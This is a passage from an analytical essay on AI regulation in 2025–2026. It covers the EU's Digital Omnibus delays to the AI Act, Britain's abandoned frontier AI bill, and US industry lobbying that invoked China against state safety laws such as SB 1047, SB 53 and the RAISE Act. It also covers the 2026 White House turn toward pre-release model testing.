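The AI Act was a much bigger target. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) (an "omnibus" is the EU's term for one law that changes several others). Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before the first large group of duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

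| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
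| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

The postponed duties require companies to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and arrange human oversight. These duties matter a great deal to job applicants and borrowers but have little to do with bioweapons or loss of control.

The legislators kept the duties aimed at those severe dangers. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk still have all their original duties on testing, security and incident reporting, and older models still get the extra two years. The one small change in this area is that the Commission can no longer approve the code of practice for general-purpose models with systemic risk through a binding act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

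The amended Act is stricter in some respects. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless their makers have taken reasonable precautions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also gained control over most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and most of the companies affected are American. The Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

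### Simplification or weaker protection?

EU officials describe the changes as simplification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote of 16 June, promises support for companies "while maintaining the law's main provisions and risk-based approach". In the preamble to the amending law, the legislators also say they are not lowering protection. Some of the changes fit this description. Bodies that certify products can submit one application instead of two, companies fill in shorter registration forms, and firms slightly too large to count as medium-sized under the EU's definition can use the simplified paperwork already available to smaller ones.

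Critics see a retreat. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) describes the May deal as weakening some of the Act's rules for industry and postponing them considerably. A little-noticed effect of the delay supports this criticism. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. Under the original timetable, any tool launched after 2 August 2026 would have had to meet them. Public authorities that use exempt tools must still comply by August 2030.

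The legislators also weakened a duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to do their best to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, overlooks this change when it says that "nothing already in force was rolled back".

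Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes from the opposite side. He thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because Brussels only gave itself more time. Most of the duties do survive on paper, but a duty that starts in December 2027 is not much use to people whom these systems judge earlier that year. The omnibus was therefore a real retreat on high-risk AI, though it hardly loosened the rules on frontier AI.

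### Missing standards and the Draghi report

The legislators defended the delay mainly on practical grounds, writing that late standards and slow preparation by member states had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following "harmonised standards", technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. By then the first standard, on quality management, had appeared, but the rest were unfinished. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

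The timing fits this explanation, because the standards were already late when the Commission proposed a delay. So does the original proposal, in which the duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and the dates that are now law were only a backstop. But missing standards cannot explain everything. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, yet it left the duties for those models unchanged and told developers to use the code of practice. Late standards also do not explain the weaker training duty, or the decision to take industrial machinery out of most of the Act and regulate its AI through separate machinery rules.

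Worries about growth explain more of the loosening. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. He urged Europe to close its innovation gap with the United States and China, but on AI he mainly compared Europe with the United States, which had produced about 70% of the leading models since 2017. He also complained that European regulation was holding innovative companies back, and a year later he called for a pause in the high-risk part of the AI Act. China featured more prominently in his chapters on clean technology and cars, so it contributed to the general alarm about competitiveness but was not the main worry about AI.

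The omnibus regulation names neither country. The legislators refer to "competitiveness and innovation", small firms and the cost of complying with overlapping laws. Their silence about China is only weak evidence that they did not see a race with it as a reason for the delay. The preamble was the obvious place to give that reason, but EU laws rarely name rival countries.

### Pressure from companies and from Washington

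Industry pressure fits the pattern of changes to the EU's rules better than any single argument about foreign rivals, although companies got only part of what they wanted. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, then proposed a shorter delay for high-risk systems four months later. Köver's article and Schaefer's *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* (2026) both draw attention to the relief for industry. The machinery exemption helps makers of factory equipment, a field in which Europe is strong, but not companies training frontier models.

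The US government also pressed the EU over its digital rules. In April 2025 American diplomats wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. On 24 November, five days after the Commission published its proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that changing their digital rules could help them get lower steel tariffs.

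These threats probably made European officials more willing to reopen the Act. But if they had been the main cause, the Commission would probably have weakened the rules that most annoyed American developers. Instead, it kept the duties on general-purpose models, started fines on schedule and gave the AI Office more power over the same companies. The delay somewhat helped American firms that sell high-risk systems, but it also helped their European competitors.

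The survival of those duties is even stronger evidence that fear of China was not the main motive. A government that thought safety rules were losing it the frontier AI race would presumably loosen the rules on frontier AI first. Suppose legislators had a 20% chance of leaving those rules in place if fear of China was their main motive, and a 60% chance if it was not. An observer who had put the probability of that motive at 30% should then lower it to about 13%. These figures are guesses, and part of the pattern could arise because repealing duties that companies already follow is more awkward than delaying future ones. Even so, there is about a 90% chance that the EU would have postponed the high-risk duties without any concern about China.

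### Britain's missing bill

Britain retreated from plans to regulate frontier AI itself. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised "appropriate" legislation on the most powerful models in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws. Ministers intended to replace the companies' voluntary testing agreements with a legal duty to submit frontier models to the government before release. They had still not published a draft when Trump took office in January 2025.

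In March 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin wrote that the question had become whether an AI bill would appear at all (*UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US*, 2025). Lord Holmes, who had introduced his own AI bill in the House of Lords, accused the government of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the House of Commons technology committee, also suspected that ministers were trying to stay close to Trump. Her suspicion is more telling because she had more reason than Holmes to give the government the benefit of the doubt, but neither had taken part in the decision.

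By June 2025 ministers were talking about a broader bill, which would take longer and would also settle a dispute over copyright and AI training. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained bills on cybersecurity, digital identity and facial recognition but no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer and spoke more often about the dangers of AI, but he did not revive the bill. In September more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then declined to "do a bill for the sake of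 doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

That argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training. In any case, the danger to Britain comes mainly from models that companies train elsewhere and sell or release there. Narayan acknowledged this a few days later in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), where he said that capable models spread openly across borders and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

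A cross-party committee of MPs thought legislation was already necessary. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law. For example, the law does not require incidents to be reported, and it gives no power to obtain access to models or to stop a dangerous system. The promised bill would have created the power to obtain access.

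The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's most candid answer on 6 December 2026, when he told the BBC that Britain might pass a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The same weekend, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported Reynolds's remark that legislating was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

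Reynolds mentioned China when explaining why Britain had little influence over the AI race, much of which he described as a great-power contest between China and the United States. The usual argument that safety rules would slow a country's developers in that race hardly applies to Britain, which has few frontier developers. Reynolds was worried that American companies would stop serving Britain, and that worry did not depend on China.

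The worry is reasonable, though Reynolds gave no example of a company threatening to leave. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set conditions for AI sold in Britain. The EU has set such conditions in its own market since August 2025, but it is only a partial guide, because it has more than six times as many people as Britain and companies have more to lose by leaving. But Britain was considering a narrower law than the EU's, aimed at a handful of companies that had mostly agreed to testing already.

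The British government stuck to its decision not to legislate but kept changing its reasons, as happened with Trump's repeal of the 2023 order. The best explanation is that Britain depends on American companies and on good relations with Washington. The copyright dispute added to the delay. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the bill would have stalled even if Britain had not been concerned about China.

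### Loosening without a lead to defend

Governments can evidently loosen AI rules for reasons unrelated to competition with China. Slow growth, unfinished standards and complaints from industry were enough to make the EU do so, and dependence on foreign suppliers was probably enough in Britain. The loosening of rules in the United States is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that rivalry with China was the cause.

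The comparison does not prove that American officials had the same motives as European ones, because they were dealing with different rules. Trump cancelled a reporting duty on frontier developers largely because it was Biden's, while the EU kept roughly the same kind of rule. The United States also had a lead to protect, so its officials could sincerely fear losing it, a fear that made little sense for Britain.

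Rivalry with China could still have shaped European law indirectly, if the US government opposed foreign AI rules because it thought they would help China, and Europeans gave in to American pressure. It is plausible that they gave in, especially Britain. But it is doubtful that concern about China was the reason for the pressure, because when Vance and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued against such rules abroad, they talked mainly about innovation, established companies and markets for American technology.

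American officials said that strict rules would make their country lose its lead over China. Many European leaders also made a very similar argument about the United States, saying that strict rules would stop Europe from catching up. Countries can use this argument to justify looser rules whether they are ahead or behind, and Britain used a version of it even though it is hardly competing.

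## Who argued that safety rules help China, and what did that do to US state laws?

American technology companies were arguing that regulation would help China years before any government had rules on frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument about facial recognition in April 2018, when senators questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

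In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 that same year. One official later concluded that the claim about a Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites.

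### What people wanted when they cited China

*When the Chips are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces the argument's history through congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and submissions to government, and sets out what each speaker wanted from the federal government. Transformer published a journalistic version of the study.

| Who cited competition with China | When | What they wanted |
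|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2018 | No tight limits on work such as facial recognition |
| A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | 2021 | More research money, five times the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces | Early 2020s | A larger military budget for AI |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | From 2024 | Tighter controls on chip exports |
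| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | The defeat of a Californian safety bill |
| The American Edge Project, a lobby group funded by Meta | 2025 | No "patchwork" of state laws |

Some of these people benefited from the policies they promoted. Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million, while the Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. This evidence shows who made the argument and who gained, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon would have bought less AI without the argument about China.

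Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), financed think tanks behind Biden's China policy and a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also funds the centre where the article's author works, and one of the study's four authors edits Transformer. People with these ties might be expected to be less critical of those who cited China to get chip controls than of those who cited it to avoid regulation. The article covers both groups and discloses the connection, but its judgements about motives need checking against original documents where those exist.

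Politicians also made the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses connected free development of AI with American values, and senators then repeated the connection. The Democrat Chris Coons suggested that AI built on values such as open markets could guard against the "Chinese system". The Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was very unlikely to be looking for an excuse to repeal Biden's policies, but after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

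Some critics reject the premise that the US is in a race with China to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", because the companies racing to build AGI are mostly American and are racing each other. If so, a rule that slowed them all equally would not give China an advantage. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because by mid-2026 US government testers estimated that the best Chinese models were only six to eight months behind. The critics have a stronger case about Beijing's aims. Transformer found no mention of AGI in China's main AI strategy, which focuses on spreading applications through the economy.

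The argument may also weaken support for safety rules in China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China calling for guardrails. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a "comparable, though not identical" pressure in Beijing to sacrifice regulation.

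### Believers with investments

Several officials who made the argument under Trump came from companies that stood to gain from it. According to Transformer, David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President JD Vance had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign.

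Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but together they supplied only about 2.5% of the $239 million it raised. The officials' careers probably mattered more than these donations, because they determined whose opinions the officials had been hearing for years.

Many of these people surely believe what they say. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and even Graylin, who criticises Washington's strategy in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that it reflects "genuine strategic concerns". In a 2026 text published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith argues with conviction that the contest will decide whether AI serves political systems that restrain power or ones that concentrate it.

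Feith expects computing power to decide the competition with China, and he thinks the United States and its allies have a substantial advantage there. Someone who agrees with him has good reason to care about chip exports and power stations, but less obvious reason to worry much about a state law that makes a few very rich companies publish a safety plan. A person can be sincerely concerned about China and still be wrong about how much of a burden a particular rule would be.

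### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first state bill on frontier safety to attract a national campaign. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to plan for the risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It used the same computing threshold as Biden's reporting duty but required far more of developers.

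Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members, arguing that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI" was China winning global dominance. Legislators still passed the bill in August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do, but said California should not wait for a catastrophe before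 acting.

The bill's threshold may not fully explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which also imposes duties only on developers of very large models and differs mainly in how much it requires of them. Shortly before the veto, he had also said publicly that he worried about a "chilling effect" on developers of open models, and his veto message began with the number of leading AI companies based in California. He probably cared more about the burden on the state's AI industry than about the threshold. He could have had that concern without any competition from China, because companies can also move to Texas. There is perhaps an 85% chance that he would have vetoed SB 1047 if nobody had brought up China.

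### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in March 2025

The companies set out their requests in more detail when the White House invited comments on its coming AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission, signed by its policy chief Chris Lehane, is the clearest statement of the race argument against state laws. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in it. That count must include "PRC" and "CCP", for the People's Republic and its ruling party, because OpenAI (2025) usually uses those terms and seldom writes "China".

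OpenAI asked for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills in the states. It listed among China's advantages the ability to benefit from American state laws, which are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". OpenAI argued that compliance would slow American developers while Chinese ones ignored the rules. Under its proposal, companies that worked with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" would be protected from state rules on frontier model security. Its example of such rules was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

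The point about enforcement has some merit, since California cannot easily fine a company in Hangzhou, especially one that lets anyone download its model for free. But counting all 781 bills makes the burden look much larger than it was, because most bills never become law and many of these had nothing to do with frontier models. OpenAI used R1's release to argue that America's lead was narrowing, but it also wrote that R1's abilities were "at best on par with several US models".

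Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that both OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek to support policies "they had been lobbying for before anyone had heard of" the company. Sacks used R1 in the same way to defend the repeal of Biden's order. Others found the case persuasive. A commentary in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), called preemption (federal action that overrides state laws) "fundamentally a debate about national security, economic dominance, and federalism".

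Anthropic (2025) started from the same premise, supporting measures to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance and leadership" in AI, but made quite different requests. It called on the White House to tighten chip controls and oversee tests of models for national security risks, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a reader's summary, lists the company's other requests, which do not include relief from state laws: a stronger AI Safety Institute, better security at AI companies, 50 gigawatts of new power, faster use of AI in government and closer study of AI's economic effects.

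Anthropic had commercial interests too, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But two American AI companies told the same officials in the same month that the country had to stay ahead of China, and they drew different conclusions. One wanted the federal government to override state safety rules, and the other wanted it to test models more. Agreeing that the country must stay ahead doesn't settle whether safety rules help or hurt its lead.

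Some of OpenAI's requests resemble what the federal government did next. The company had suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" for industry, which would compare American AI with that of adversaries and check foreign models for back doors. Less than three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it tasks much like those OpenAI had proposed. Biden had already made it the industry's main contact, so that overlap is little evidence of OpenAI's influence. But the work on foreign models was new, which suggests that officials either listened to OpenAI or had been thinking along the same lines. If they listened, industry pressure helped preserve a testing body.

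The request for preemption was harder to grant. As OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress".

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ban on enforcing most state AI laws for ten years and set no federal safety rules in their place. Supporters said that developers could not win a race while obeying 50 sets of rules. The head of the American Edge Project warned that state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", and Senator Ted Cruz, who led the proposal in the Senate, had said at a hearing that month that America had to beat China. At the same hearing Altman asked more modestly for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

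The House vote is weak evidence of how many members found this argument convincing, because the bill also covered taxes and health care. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have opposed it.

In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support within a day or so. Seventeen Republican governors had also written to object. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

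The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the proposal once the compromise had collapsed and the proposal was lost. But the outcome was still a defeat for the race argument, which had the support of the White House and much of the industry, and a Republican majority to persuade. Blackburn and the governors were not soft on China, but they cared more about protecting children and musicians and about the right of states to make their own laws. The proposal failed even though, as Samm Sacks says, attaching the word China to a proposal may get most things done in Washington.

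### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two states then passed frontier safety laws. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. An expert panel he appointed after the veto had recommended more openness from developers, and Wiener based the new bill largely on its advice. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

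| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
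| Start | None | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For the largest developers, these laws restored some of the requirements Trump had cancelled when he revoked Biden's order. They also went further on public disclosure. Biden's officials could demand test results in confidence, while California requires the biggest companies to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million if they break the law, for instance by not following their own plan.

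But the legislators dropped the strongest duties before the bills became law. New York's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Hochul's amendments removed that ban. A simpler explanation than the warnings about China is that developers had fought those duties hardest and both governors wanted laws the industry would accept. By 2025 several large developers had promised in Seoul to publish safety plans, and some had done so, which made a legal duty to publish them easy to accept. The argument about China may have strengthened the companies' case somewhat, but neither governor's stated reasons suggest that it was decisive.

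### The December 2025 order

After failing in Congress, Trump tried to act alone. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. When he signed it, he justified the order by saying that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He had not used this race argument to justify revoking Biden's order eleven months earlier.

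The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That penalty resembled the one Cruz had tried to get through the Senate.

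The order also raised an objection unrelated to China or bioweapons. It singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, on the ground that the law might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. This was the old objection to ideological bias. The companies had also been asking for preemption since March. Trump would probably have signed a similar order without any concern about China, with perhaps a 70% chance. That figure is lower than for the repeal of Biden's order because officials had by then publicly linked AI rules to competition with China for almost a year, and because Trump had made no campaign promise to sign such an order.

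The order could not cancel state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC is not neutral, having opposed every federal attempt at preemption, but OpenAI took the same position in its footnote. Trump could still threaten states with lawsuits and lost money, and ask Congress to try preemption again.

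In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It covered child protection and intellectual property but left out the protections against critical harm in the Californian and New York laws, as the student newspaper The Oxford Blue noted in *How did AI turn political*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicted with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to invalidate state laws in this way.

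Colorado did weaken its law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may well have hurried the legislators, but Polis had doubted the law since signing it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it once in 2025, before Trump's order. The dropped duties concerned decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Neither California nor New York repealed its frontier AI law.

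The argument was most effective with the president, who could act on it without a vote and whose advisers already believed it. Legislators had to weigh it against constituents' worries about children, jobs and fraud, and most were not persuaded. This may be why the campaign against state laws produced many federal documents in a year but little law.

### Election money and a federal bill

The industry also tried to influence which lawmakers were elected. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not co-ordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to back politicians friendly to the industry and to fight any policy that might, in its words, help China "gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two more super PACs to influence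 state politics. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

The obvious target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race, according to Sledge's analysis of campaign records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

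That total includes money spent for Bores as well as against him. The other large network, Public First, favours regulation and had received $20 million from Anthropic. His defeat does not show that voters disliked the RAISE Act, which was already law by then. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The spending may still have served as a warning to other state politicians, but that would be hard to see in election results.

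The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races by late October, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank. It had also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' combined spending at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving about $80 million from AI. Most of the money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. It was a bad year for Republicans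 generally, so this is weak evidence that voters were punishing the industry. But the losses left the companies with fewer allies in Congress than they had spent money to elect.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

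In July the sponsors took the part on frontier models out of the draft and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. States could not add new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still protect minors, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and enforce their general laws. Obernolte, a Republican, was now using the language of the race to recommend audits that neither California nor New York requires. He said the bill would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", in a statement carried by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for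 advanced AI* (2026).

The bill had not become law by early December. In September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between state laws to remain, possibly alongside a federal standard.

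On 19 November Trahan proposed leaving the states more power, under what she calls "floor preemption". Federal law would replace weaker state laws and apply where a state had none, but states could keep any law that protected people more. In eighteen months the proposed terms for states had gone from a ten-year ban with no federal rules to a national minimum that they could exceed. Trahan's proposal does not settle who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which Broadband Breakfast lists among the disputes facing the new Congress.

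## Why did Washington bring back model testing in 2026 while still citing China?

While Congress argued over state laws, the White House began asking more of AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump invited developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed controls that took two models off the market. Trump had said in May that the United States must protect its lead over China, and he repeated this in September. Because policy moved in both directions while the rivalry continued, the year is a good test of whether rivalry alone is enough to make a government drop safety rules.

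### Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

The alarm began with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic had already decided against a wide release, and it shared Mythos with the government and a small group of companies that make widely used software.

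Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes what followed as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for this one model, in which the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to OpenAI's own tests and the British institute's, but the government did not examine OpenAI's expansion of access as closely.

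By mid-May officials had spent weeks negotiating an executive order to replace these improvised arrangements. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign the order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

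On the day Trump rejected a safety measure that was ready for his signature, he named China as a reason. He had not mentioned China when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Of the American decisions in this period, this one offers the most direct evidence that competition with China explains the retreat from safety commitments.

Reports of what people told Trump in private also partly support it. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, called him that morning. The Jakarta Post (2026) relayed reports that Sacks warned the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. White House officials had thought he supported the order. Two other fears that Kahn attributes to Sacks do not depend on competition with China: that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

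Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies were developing advanced models, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied killing the order. According to Semafor's sources, the industry campaign succeeded because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who already wanted faster development.

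One source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. People in the industry also raised practical objections, asking why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding security flaws and whether the 90-day period would prevent companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

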